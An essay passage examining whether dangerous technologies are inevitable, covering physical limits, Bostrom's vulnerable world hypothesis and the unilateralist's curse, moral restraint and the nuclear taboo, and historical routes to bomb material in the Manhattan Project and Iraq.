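Deutsch's principle applies to each task separately, so it doesn't imply that people could perform them all. The 100-part machine from earlier has 10^100 possible designs. If engineers could turn every atom in the observable universe into 100-atom machines, and replace them all with new designs every second, they would build 10^78 designs a second and need 10^22 seconds to finish, more than 20,000 times the present age of the universe. A 200-part machine would take about 10^122 seconds. In reality they would have far less matter to work with. Sandberg notes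 that the expansion of the universe limits how much of it anyone can reach, and that the matter will probably decay.

His reply that only significant capabilities matter works well for computers, which have run on relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. It is less convincing for a capability that only a tiny fraction of designs would provide. Nobody can search 10^100 designs by trial and error, so engineers need a theory to narrow the search. Finding that theory may take a very long time, which the phrase "given the right knowledge" leaves out.

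### Four hard limits

A physical limit applies to every route at once. Deutsch gives the example of a perpetual motion machine. An inventor who hears only that the axle exerts too little torque on the wheel may waste years modifying the machine, but one who understands that it would violate conservation of energy knows that no modification will make it work.

Deutsch points out that conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion only because energy also has a lowest possible level. Otherwise a machine could supply energy for ever as its own energy fell further below zero.

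Conservation of energy, combined with E = mc², also limits bombs. A kilogram of matter can release at most 9 × 10^16 joules, as much as about 21 million tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed a city by converting less than a gram of matter, so this limit is far too high to protect one. The limit also covers only the energy that a weapon carries, and a weapon can release energy already stored in its surroundings, as a match does when it starts a forest fire.

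The second law of thermodynamics states that the total entropy of an isolated system, roughly its disorder, never falls. It excludes an engine that runs in a cycle and turns heat entirely into work, so no ship can sail the ocean just by cooling the water around it. If an engine takes in heat at absolute temperature T₁ and discards waste heat at a lower temperature T₂, the largest share it can turn into work is

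1 − T₂/T₁.

A heat engine operating between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half of the heat it takes in into work. The second law of thermodynamics, which sets this limit, also sets a minimum energy for sorting things. In Clearer Thinking's *Physical limits and the long-term future* (2024), a podcast interview, Sandberg describes mining and recycling as sorting operations that require at least this much energy.

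No signal, vehicle or weapon can travel faster than light, which moves at about 300,000 kilometres a second. Nobody could direct events near another star without waiting years for each reply. On Earth the limit offers little protection, because a light-speed signal can reach the far side of the planet in less than a tenth of a second.

The fourth limit concerns computing. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at absolute temperature T takes at least

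E = kT ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Before someone erases a bit, it may be 0 or 1. Afterwards it has a single known value, and by the second law the lost uncertainty has to go somewhere else, usually into the surroundings as heat.

Only computing operations that lose information must dissipate energy. Sandberg explains that flipping a bit need not dissipate any in principle, since a second flip restores the bit. But an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, loses information because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

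At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the bound is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. A human brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which at that temperature is enough to erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

Published estimates of the brain's computation are much lower. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 floating-point operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and that more than 10^21 are unlikely to be needed.

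These figures can't be compared directly with the number of erasures, because an ordinary chip erases many bits in each floating-point operation, such as multiplying two long decimal numbers. If each operation erased 10,000 bits, 20 watts would allow at most 7 × 10^17 operations a second, still 700 times Carlsmith's 10^15. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run its steps backwards, could erase far fewer bits. Neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so Carlsmith's figure describes how many operations a computer would need to do the same work as the brain.

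Landauer's bound leaves room for a machine that computes as much as a brain on the same power. Existing computers are very far from the bound, according to Sandberg. Reversible machines could get below it, but they would have to run cold or slowly to work well.

### Costly instead of impossible

Physics has protected people from nuclear weapons mainly by making them expensive, and the expense does not come from the energy they release. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen calculated that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost around $50,000 if bought as electricity at five cents a kilowatt-hour. He estimated that a large American hydrogen bomb cost only about $8,000 per kiloton, including development.

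The material is much harder to get. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. The second law of thermodynamics requires at least about 50 kilojoules to extract a kilogram of it at room temperature, enough to warm a cup of water by 50 degrees. Modern centrifuges use several hundred thousand times as much, because the isotopes are chemically almost identical and differ in weight by only about 1 per cent. No known law requires that much energy, so a better method could use less.

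In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object. Szilard cannot persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, the excluded students and professors will try to guess the reason, and some will succeed. Once cities start to explode, states can confiscate glass and batteries, but they will never find them all. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live under constant surveillance, and anyone caught with forbidden materials is executed on the spot. In the pessimistic version, society collapses, and the danger returns whenever people relearn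 how to make glass and electricity.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

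In the semi-anarchic default condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law in secret, and no world authority can reliably settle problems between states when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. The hypothesis predicts ruin only while this condition lasts. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

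For easy weapons, the prediction follows from large numbers. If N people could use a weapon in a given year, and each has an independent chance q of doing so, the chance that nobody uses it is

(1 − q)^N.

Suppose each person with the means to attack has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. If a thousand people have the means, the chance of a year without an attack is 99.9 per cent. With a million people it is 37 per cent, and with ten million it is about one in 22,000. The risk rises only because more people have the means. The damage from each attack matters too. Bostrom thinks civilisation might survive if five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year, but probably not if the same effort could produce a pathogen that kills billions.

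Some of the dangers Bostrom describes don't depend on a technology being easy to use. A technology might give an advantage to whichever state struck first, or give millions of people an incentive to each do slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe. It might also carry a risk that nobody has noticed. Before the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky they made this mistake rather than one about whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

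### Is the world vulnerable?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. Many people claim this, he writes, but he has yet to see a data series that shows it for guns, poison, germs or computer hacking. He cites Sandberg, who found that weapons became steeply more lethal up to the hydrogen bomb, but that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles were about equally lethal per dollar. Sandberg also found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. This is a good answer to anyone who says the danger is already rising steadily, but a weaker one to Bostrom, because a black ball could arrive without any trend leading up to it. In Bostrom's thought experiment, a chart of small-group violence drawn in 1932 would have given no warning.

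Hanson also objects to basing policy on extreme and unlikely cases, and complains that Bostrom says almost nothing about the dangers of stronger government. His objection seems right about policy, though it doesn't affect whether the urn holds a black ball. A world authority able to watch everyone could itself do enormous harm, and anyone arguing for one has to count that risk.

The urn also has faults as a model. The colours of real inventions can change, since a good vaccine makes some later pathogens less dangerous. People also don't have to draw blindly. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes mapping possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, to locate the dangerous ones in advance. Such a map would help most where scientists already understand the principles. A map made in 1937 would not have included uranium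 fission, which had not yet been discovered.

Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the idea that even without stronger government, people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. He says he implicitly believed this for most of his life but now has doubts. There are also positions between the two, such as the view that ruin is a serious risk but far from certain.

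### Is past luck evidence about the next technology?

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's science fiction story "Three Worlds Collide" (2009), a character called the Ship's Confessor similarly asks his commander to imagine that the ancient Greeks could have made the equivalent of nuclear weapons from materials lying around. The commander replies that history "would have been shorter." The Confessor then asks how anyone knows that physics doesn't allow cheap superweapons, since a physicist who discovered one would be unlikely to announce it.

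Bostrom's thought experiment gives some reason to doubt this last point. He argues that dangerous secrets leak and that other scientists rediscover them. If so, a cheap superweapon discovered decades ago would probably be known by now. No such weapon is publicly known, which is fair evidence that nobody has found one yet but much weaker evidence that none is possible.

The record of past inventions is less reassuring than it looks, even if they really are like draws from a well-mixed urn. Suppose someone begins by treating every possible share of black balls as equally likely. After n draws without a black ball, the chance that the next m draws are also safe is

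(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 100 safe draws, the next one is about 99 per cent likely to be safe, but the chance that the next 100 are all safe is only about 50 per cent. These figures are optimistic because they assume that future inventions will be no more powerful than past ones, and they ignore the fact that only survivors can count past draws.

A substance's absence from nature is also weak evidence that it would be hard to make. Nielsen considers ice-nine, a fictional form of ice that would freeze all the water it touched. Ice-nine might be easy to make even though it has never formed by chance, because water molecules have so many possible arrangements that billions of years of random motion have produced only a tiny fraction of them. Someone who understood water well could aim straight for the dangerous arrangements.

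Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But with a little oxygen and an intense spark, they could ignite the sand, which would burn hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide and release more oxygen. The fire could then spread across the planet. Until the inhabitants learned a good deal of chemistry, their long history without fires would look like proof that they were safe.

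That planet has the same laws of physics as Earth and differs only in its sand and air. Nielsen concludes that such dangers depend on accidents of history as well as on physics. For example, how deadly a new virus is depends partly on what existing immune systems can fight off. Uranium happens to be hard to separate, but that is no reason to expect that an engineered virus would need anything as hard to obtain.

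## Can moral law hold technology back?

The second premise of the inevitability argument is that no moral law acts on events. People can break a moral law, but nothing breaks a physical one. When physicists observe something that breaks a supposed law of nature, they conclude that they had the law wrong, whereas when somebody breaks a promise, other people blame the person and keep the rule.

The premise sounds obvious when stated this way, but many people reason as if it were false. Millikan did so openly when he credited the creator with "fool-proof elements".

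### A universe that enforces nothing

The AI researcher and essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky states the premise most clearly in *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008). He starts with the God he believed in as a child in an Orthodox Jewish family. This God leaves many prayers unanswered, as good parents refuse many requests, but would prevent a sufficiently awful event. Similarly, loving parents who want a child to become self-reliant still don't let a toddler get run over by a car.

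Yudkowsky then asks whether a programmer could escape this God by building a simulated universe. His example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and all other cells die or stay dead. A large enough grid can carry out any computation, so Yudkowsky thinks it could in principle contain conscious beings. If these beings were tortured, God could still intervene by changing the computer's transistors.

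But suppose the programmer only asks what would follow mathematically from this starting pattern and these rules. God can't change the answer, unless he can do what is logically impossible. In that hypothetical world, someone like Genghis Khan could murder a million people and live more happily than most. Even completely innocent victims would be saved only if the right cells happened to be alive, because the rules are based on counts of neighbouring cells.

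Yudkowsky concludes that people live in a universe whose physical laws contain no exception for extreme cases. He thinks many atheists still expect one, and trust that democracies will never legalise torture or that no future technology could do more harm than all the good technology has done so far. In reply, he asks what prohibits either outcome.

A religious believer can reject the last step, since the essay doesn't argue that God does not exist. For everyone else, that step removes a guarantee of safety but doesn't make disaster more likely. The rules of Life allow both the Khan's crimes and a successful revolt against him. Likewise, the neutrality of physics is no reason to expect that people will build a terrible weapon.

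The essay even contains an argument against inevitability. Yudkowsky thinks the evidence suggests that the Second World War would not have happened if Hitler had become an architect, because Hitler's personality drove events, often against the advice of his generals. In his view, many people believe somebody else would have taken Hitler's place because they can't accept that millions of deaths might depend on a small accident. Heisenberg's similar claim that the individual scientist is replaceable may well be true of the discovery of fission, where he could name the likely replacements, but it isn't true in general.

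Yudkowsky also ends with some hope that people could protect themselves. He writes that they can't change fundamental physics, but "we could build some guardrails and put down some padding".

### Moral truths without enforcement

None of this counts against moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Nothing in nature stops a shopkeeper from writing that 2 + 3 = 6, but the sum is still wrong. Likewise, the Khan's murders can be wrong even if he dies rich and content. A realist can therefore accept everything Yudkowsky says about physics.

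Some moral realists claim that moral facts help to explain events. In *The Arc of the Moral Universe* (1997), the philosopher Joshua Cohen argued that the injustice of slavery contributed to its end. He reasoned that slavery violated the interests of the enslaved, who resisted it, and that others recognised the injustice and turned against it. If Cohen is right, it is too strong to say that no moral law acts on events. But the injustice had its effect through slaves who rebelled and people who campaigned, and it would have had no effect if they had all been powerless or indifferent.

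A technology's wrongness can hold it back only if somebody recognises that it is wrong, cares enough to act, and is in a position to make a difference. Mistaken moral beliefs can also hold technology back. A chemist who wrongly thinks vaccines are sinful will refuse to make them as firmly as another refuses to make nerve gas.

### Does judging something wrong move people?

Philosophers disagree about how closely the first two of these conditions are connected. According to motivational internalism, anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is at least somewhat motivated not to do it. On this view, someone who says that working on a bioweapon is wrong but feels no reluctance to do it has not sincerely judged it wrong. Externalists think a person can make the judgement without having the motivation, and that most people who judge something wrong avoid it because they also happen to want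 to do what is right.

If the strongest form of internalism were true, moral knowledge would be a powerful safeguard. The British philosopher R. M. Hare held that someone who sincerely accepts that he ought to do something will do it, if he is physically and psychologically able to. The obvious difficulty is weakness of will. A weapons designer may keep his job because he has a mortgage, even though he believes he ought to resign.

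Most internalists therefore make the weaker claim that moral judgement always brings some motivation, which other motives can outweigh. Even this may be too strong. In *Desiring the Bad* (1979), Michael Stocker pointed out that people who are exhausted or in despair can see that something is good yet have no wish to pursue it. Michael Smith responded to such cases in *The Moral Problem* (1994) by saying that a moral judgement motivates people insofar as they are practically rational. This defence is plausible, but it makes internalism much less useful for predicting what engineers will do, since nobody can assume that they will be rational in this sense.

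The amoralist, who knows that something is wrong and doesn't care, is a harder case. David Brink argued in the 1980s that such a person is conceivable, so the link between moral judgement and motivation can't be necessary. Internalists can reply, as Hare did, that the amoralist uses "wrong" in inverted commas to mean only what other people call wrong. This dispute makes no difference to anyone worried about a weapon, because the amoralist will build it whichever description is correct.

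A proof of internalism would not settle whether moral belief can hold technology back. Internalists and externalists can agree that most people care about doing right and that greed often outweighs this concern. The answer depends on how many people care, how much they care, and whether the rest are enough to develop the technology without them.

### The duty not to build

Several thinkers have argued that people have moral duties in how they develop and use technology, whether or not they obey them. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas made this case in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that earlier ethics dealt mostly with how people treat contemporaries who live near them, while modern technology can affect people who will live centuries from now and may determine whether there are any. He therefore proposed that people should act so that the effects of their actions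 are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". In his view, a person may risk her own life for a great gain, but not the existence of humanity. He also held that when forecasts of a technology's effects conflict, people should give more weight to the bad one.

This rule is hard to apply when doing without a technology is also dangerous. If a laboratory's work might either start a pandemic or provide the vaccine that stops one, both doing the work and forgoing it could lead to disaster, and we can't choose between them by fear alone.

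Jonas understood that a valid duty doesn't enforce itself. He wrote that an ethical theory needs both a rational ground for obligation and a psychological account of how it moves the will. His model for both was a newborn baby, because the adults around it can hardly fail to notice that its helplessness obliges them to act. Future generations aren't present in this way. Jonas therefore thought people had a duty to imagine the distant effects of their actions, and a second duty to work up a feeling to match, because he didn't assume it would come by itself.

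The Catholic Church has long taught that "what is technically possible is not for that very reason morally admissible," as *Donum Vitae*, a 1987 Vatican instruction on reproductive medicine, put it. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note published in January 2025, applies the same teaching to artificial intelligence. It denies that every technical advance is real human progress, and it repeats Pope Francis's call for a ban on weapons that choose to kill without human control. This teaching is consistent with the second premise, since the Church would not need to forbid something that could not happen. The teaching can still affect what gets built in laboratories and hospitals where Catholics make the decisions, and in countries where they vote.

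Hasan Ozbekhan, a Turkish-born planner who later helped found the Club of Rome, was more interested in how people come to ignore such limits. The title of his 1967 paper, *The Triumph of Technology: "Can" Implies "Ought"*, reverses a principle associated with Kant, that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Ozbekhan complained that industrial societies had let feasibility replace values, with planners assuming that they should do whatever they could.

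Ozbekhan was describing a habit of moving from "can" to "ought". The reasoning is plainly bad, since anyone can poison a well and no one ought to. But if Ozbekhan is right about the habit, some of the momentum that people attribute to technology comes from a belief about what is worth doing. Von Neumann's question about the hydrogen bomb, "when do we start calculating?", sounds like an example, though his fear of the Soviet Union may have been reason enough for him. Beliefs of this kind push technology forward in the same way that moral objections hold it back, and people can give up the beliefs as well as the objections.

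### When one actor is enough

Even widespread moral restraint may fail if many actors can each go ahead alone. Suppose 200 laboratories could release a dangerous organism, and each has a 1 per cent chance of deciding to do so. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^200,

or about 87 per cent. So 99 per cent reliability in each laboratory gives the group only about a 13 per cent chance of avoiding a release.

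People who mean well can also go ahead with a harmful technology. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine agents who all want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the value of an initiative, with a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. A harmful initiative goes ahead if even one agent mistakenly judges it beneficial, so the outcome depends on the largest error in its favour. If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each agent has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly approving. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50 per cent with four agents and about 82 per cent with ten.

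One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier who brought in a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859, expecting them to do "little harm" and provide some hunting. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits stripped large areas of farmland. Another example is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the danger from Germany was greater and confided in colleagues. According to the paper, this started the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

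As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which says that people who find they could act alone should become less willing to do so. They might share their evidence, demand a larger expected benefit before acting, or accept a majority vote. In the example above, the chance that at least one of five agents wrongly approves is about 58 per cent, but the chance that a majority does is about 3 per cent. But an agent can still ignore the vote and act, so the remedy depends on the same restraint that was in doubt.

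It would also have stopped some admirable people. The paper's example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises the admission that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. This is a reasonable defence of whistleblowers and dissident scientists, but it carries less weight for a technology that might kill millions, because a long record of useful dissent can't make up for one irreversible disaster.

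The 87 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumption that the laboratories decide independently. If all 200 relied on the same report and always reached the same decision, the chance of a release would be only 1 per cent. Real cases usually lie somewhere between. Suppose that nine times out of ten a strong shared norm keeps each laboratory's chance at 0.1 per cent, while in the tenth case the norm has collapsed and each has a 9.1 per cent chance. The average for a single laboratory is still 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one goes ahead drops to about 26 per cent. A shared norm can therefore prevent a release far more often than 200 independent decisions with the same average risk, although when it fails, it fails at every laboratory at once. The chance can also exceed 87 per cent if laboratories differ so much in outlook that at least one is nearly always keen to go ahead.

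Moral restraint also depends on how many people must exercise it. Few governments can afford a nuclear arsenal, and only a few leaders at any time can decide whether to use one. Restraint is therefore more likely to hold with nuclear weapons than it would be with a plague that any competent biologist could make.

### The nuclear taboo

In 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said it was a "certainty" that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years. No country has used one in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, who quotes Snow at the start of *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), believes this is partly because of a taboo, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong.

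Deterrence, the usual explanation for why leaders do not use nuclear weapons, accounts for only some cases. Tannenwald (1999), in an earlier article also called *The Nuclear Taboo*, accepts that fear of nuclear retaliation explains why the United States and the Soviet Union did not use them against each other from about the late 1950s. But the United States also held back when it had a monopoly or an overwhelming lead, and later against North Vietnam and Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons. Britain did not use them against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them.

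Tannenwald's best evidence comes from leaders who disliked the taboo. During the Korean War, President Eisenhower told his advisers that nuclear weapons were simply another weapon in the arsenal. In March 1953 he agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that "somehow or other" the "tabu" on using them "would have to be destroyed". Dulles said the United States could not use an atomic bomb given the current state of world opinion. The two men were speaking privately, so they were not trying to impress an enemy, and they seemed more worried about public opinion than about Soviet retaliation. Still, the taboo was never fully tested. In May the National Security Council approved a plan for atomic attacks on China if the peace talks failed, and a few weeks later the Chinese accepted terms. Tannenwald concludes that the taboo delayed any decision to use nuclear weapons.

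By the Vietnam War, some American leaders had come to share the belief. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that he had privately advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, although official policy was to threaten first use. At a conference in 1997 he said that using them in Vietnam would have been neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable, and denied that world opinion was the reason they were not used. Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist who promoted small nuclear weapons for the war, found that State Department planners opposed even a design whose nuclear explosion would have only conventional effects on the target.

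President Nixon had no moral scruples about using nuclear weapons, as far as Tannenwald can tell. In 1969 his staff planned a massive attack on North Vietnam, possibly including nuclear strikes on supply routes. He cancelled it after huge protests against the war, and his memoirs suggest that the public furor was the reason. Nixon is close to the philosophers' amoralist, at least on this subject. A moral belief he didn't share could still restrain him, because other people held it and could punish him for ignoring it. Externalists and internalists can both accept this, and it means that a taboo can be effective even if some people don't believe in it.

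American restraint also has practical explanations. Leaders feared a wider war with China, and in Korea some officers saw few good targets and had no troops trained for nuclear battle. Tannenwald replies that these practical reasons partly came from the taboo, since Truman's dislike of the bomb had slowed planning and left the army unprepared. That may be true, but it makes her theory harder to test. If reluctance to use a weapon can always lie behind a practical objection, historians will struggle to find a case that counts against the theory. She does, however, claim only that the taboo is a necessary part of the explanation, not that it explains most of the restraint.

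The larger limitation for the inevitability argument is that the taboo applies to using nuclear weapons, not building them. Governments kept building them as the taboo grew stronger, and by the 1980s the world had nearly 70,000. Moral objections to the hydrogen bomb in 1949 did not prevent it. The taboo is good evidence that moral belief can affect what powerful people do with a technology they have, but much weaker evidence that it can stop them from acquiring one.

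### What the surveys found

Tannenwald relied on archives and memoirs. Later researchers tested the taboo by experiment, usually by asking members of the public what they would do in an imaginary crisis. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published the first well-known study, *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They told Americans that al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, which the United States could attack with conventional or nuclear weapons. They varied the chance that each would succeed. Only about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work. The three researchers concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them mainly by their military usefulness.

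Sagan and Valentino then tried a harder case, modelled on the choice President Truman faced in 1945. Their 2015 survey, described in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a war with Iran. They could choose to continue a ground invasion, in which about 20,000 American soldiers would die, or to launch a nuclear strike on an Iranian city, which would kill about 100,000 civilians. Fifty-six per cent preferred the nuclear strike. Another group read that the attack would use conventional weapons and kill just as many people, and 67 per cent of them preferred it to the invasion. The 11-point difference suggests that some people object to nuclear weapons in particular, but it is small compared with the majorities in both groups who were willing to kill 100,000 civilians.

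The wording may have influenced these answers. In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) repeated a key question from the Iran study with variations. They found that Americans believe strongly that targeting civilians is wrong, and judged that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life. Carpenter told UMass Amherst that they chose the most neutral question they could, because researchers who phrase a question in the right way "can get people to say almost anything." This warning applies to their more reassuring replication as well as to the first study.

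Other experiments show that people's answers depend on what they have in mind. Koch and Wells (2021), summarised in Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support*, found that Americans given vivid information about the effects of a nuclear attack were less likely to support one, for both moral and self-interested reasons. People were also readier to support an attack if the president made the decision than if they had to make it themselves. This fits Jonas's suggestion that people have to work at imagining distant harm before they feel responsible for it. Surveys in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, found between 37 and 54 per cent support for nuclear use in scenarios where the target had no nuclear weapons. Support was no lower when an ally or partner carried out the attack.

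Researchers who have run versions of the Iran scenario since 2019 conclude in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) that people share no general attitude to nuclear weapons in war, and that much depends on the context and the individual. A taboo in the strict sense, something people refuse even to consider, would not vary so much. But the Russian threats during the war in Ukraine don't seem to have weakened whatever aversion Russians have. A survey experiment in Russia by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco, reported in Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*, found that public opinion on using nuclear weapons against NATO countries stayed stable after the invasion.

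Ordinary people don't launch missiles, and their survey answers have no consequences for them, so none of these results directly refutes Tannenwald's account of what presidents did. But the results are relevant to the kind of restraint she found in Nixon, which depended on what he expected the public to tolerate. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment with British parliamentarians and with British and American government employees. When they read that the public supported using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none, they were more willing to endorse it. In 1958 Eisenhower believed that half of Americans opposed his nuclear policy. If he had seen a poll in which 56 per cent would back a nuclear attack on a city, he would have had one less reason to hold back.

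## When one route is blocked, does engineering find another?

The third premise of the inevitability argument is that when one route to a capability fails, another will work. Because the premise is about capabilities, a failed machine does not refute it. Charles Babbage conceived a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and Sandberg notes that nobody built most of it until 1991, although workshops in Babbage's time could probably have made the parts precisely enough. By 1991 electronic computers had been doing such calculations for more than forty years, so people had gained the capability without Babbage's machine.

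The premise is that some other design will work, at a price somebody will pay, before everyone who wants the capability gives up. This is a stronger claim than saying engineers can always think of another design.

### Routes and chokepoints

Suppose a capability has five possible routes, each with a 30 per cent chance of working, and that the success of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that at least one works is

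1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 ≈ 0.83.

Each of these routes is likely to fail, but it would be wrong to conclude that nobody will get the capability.

Now suppose that all five routes also need the same scarce input, perhaps a rare material, and that there is only a 40 per cent chance of obtaining it. The chance of success falls to

0.4 × 0.83 ≈ 0.33.

An input that every known route needs is a chokepoint, because anyone who controls it controls all the routes. Extra routes that also need it make little difference. Going from five routes to ten raises the chance of success from 83 to 97 per cent if the routes are independent, but only from 33 to 39 per cent if they all need the scarce input. In that case, no number of routes can raise the chance above 40 per cent.

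A chokepoint also changes what people should conclude from failure. If the routes are independent, a sixth route still has a 30 per cent chance after five have failed. But suppose they share an input and nobody can tell in advance whether it is obtainable. Even with the input, all five would fail about 17 per cent of the time, so after five failures the chance that the input is obtainable is

(0.4 × 0.17) / (0.4 × 0.17 + 0.6) ≈ 0.10.

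The sixth route now has only a 3 per cent chance, down from 12 per cent at the start.

The third premise is therefore strong when there are many independent routes and weak when the routes share a chokepoint. Besides a material, the chokepoint may be an undiscovered piece of theory or one government's willingness to pay. Someone may also discover a route that avoids the chokepoint. This worries people who hope to control AI through advanced computer chips, since better training methods might need fewer of them. The new route may be safer than the old one, as it was when manufacturers found substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals.

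### Material for the atomic bomb

Every atomic bomb so far has needed highly enriched uranium or plutonium. That makes these materials a chokepoint, but there are several ways to obtain them.

In the spring of 1942 the leaders of the American bomb project were considering five methods, three for enriching uranium and two for making plutonium in reactors. They couldn't tell which would work, so they backed all five. They soon dropped one of the enrichment methods, the centrifuge, which spins uranium gas at great speed to separate the isotopes. They expected most of the uranium for the first bombs to come from another, electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to bend beams of charged uranium atoms and so sort the isotopes. Davis and Kay report in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that engineers ran into serious problems when they scaled it up at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The project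 eventually combined methods, including one it had at first passed over, and by August 1945 it had produced enough uranium for one bomb and enough plutonium for two.

The United States gave up electromagnetic separation after the war because gaseous diffusion, the third of the original enrichment methods, worked better. The centrifuge, which the Americans had dropped during the war, is now the standard way to enrich uranium. German and Austrian engineers taken to the Soviet Union after the war solved many of its mechanical problems in the 1950s. The Americans were right that they could not get it working in time for the war, but that did not mean it would never work.

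The wartime project had ample money, and nobody was in a position to stop it. Iraq's programme is a harder test because other countries were trying to block it. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, which Israel feared would produce plutonium for bombs. Iraqi officials later told inspectors that the attack had led them to enrich uranium in secret. Davis and Kay, who took part in the inspections, say that Iraq's real intentions for the reactor remain unknown.

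From 1982, Iraqi scientists explored five enrichment methods at the same time. They decided against gaseous diffusion, partly because buying the equipment might attract attention. They put most of their effort into electromagnetic separation, which suited a country with plenty of cheap electricity. The United States had declassified much of its wartime research on the method, and export controls did not cover the equipment.

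Foreign governments did not expect this. Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that neither the Americans nor the Russians believed any country would use a method they considered obsolete. Intelligence agencies also assumed they would spot a plant early if it was so large and used so much power. Davis and Kay call the oversight "a major prewar intelligence error" and also blame independent experts.

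After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered inspections in Iraq. Thorne (1992), who led one of the International Atomic Energy Agency's teams, describes them in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*. The first inspectors arrived in May looking for centrifuges. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, they found a site that Iraq had declared as a transformer factory, but its electricity supply was far larger than such a factory would need. A defector then described an electromagnetic programme, and veterans of the American wartime work studied photographs of the buildings. In late June, inspectors climbed a water tower at a military camp and saw about a hundred lorries leaving by the back. Colleagues followed the convoy by car and photographed the equipment on board. Iraq declared the programme on 7 July. Experts had been partly right about centrifuges, because Iraq was pursuing those as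 well (Wisconsin Project, *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*).

Thorne objected to calling the electromagnetic method obsolete. Computers and particle accelerators had improved a great deal since 1945, and the method could work for a government that did not care much about cost. He advised people trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons to "keep an open mind and not discount any possibility."

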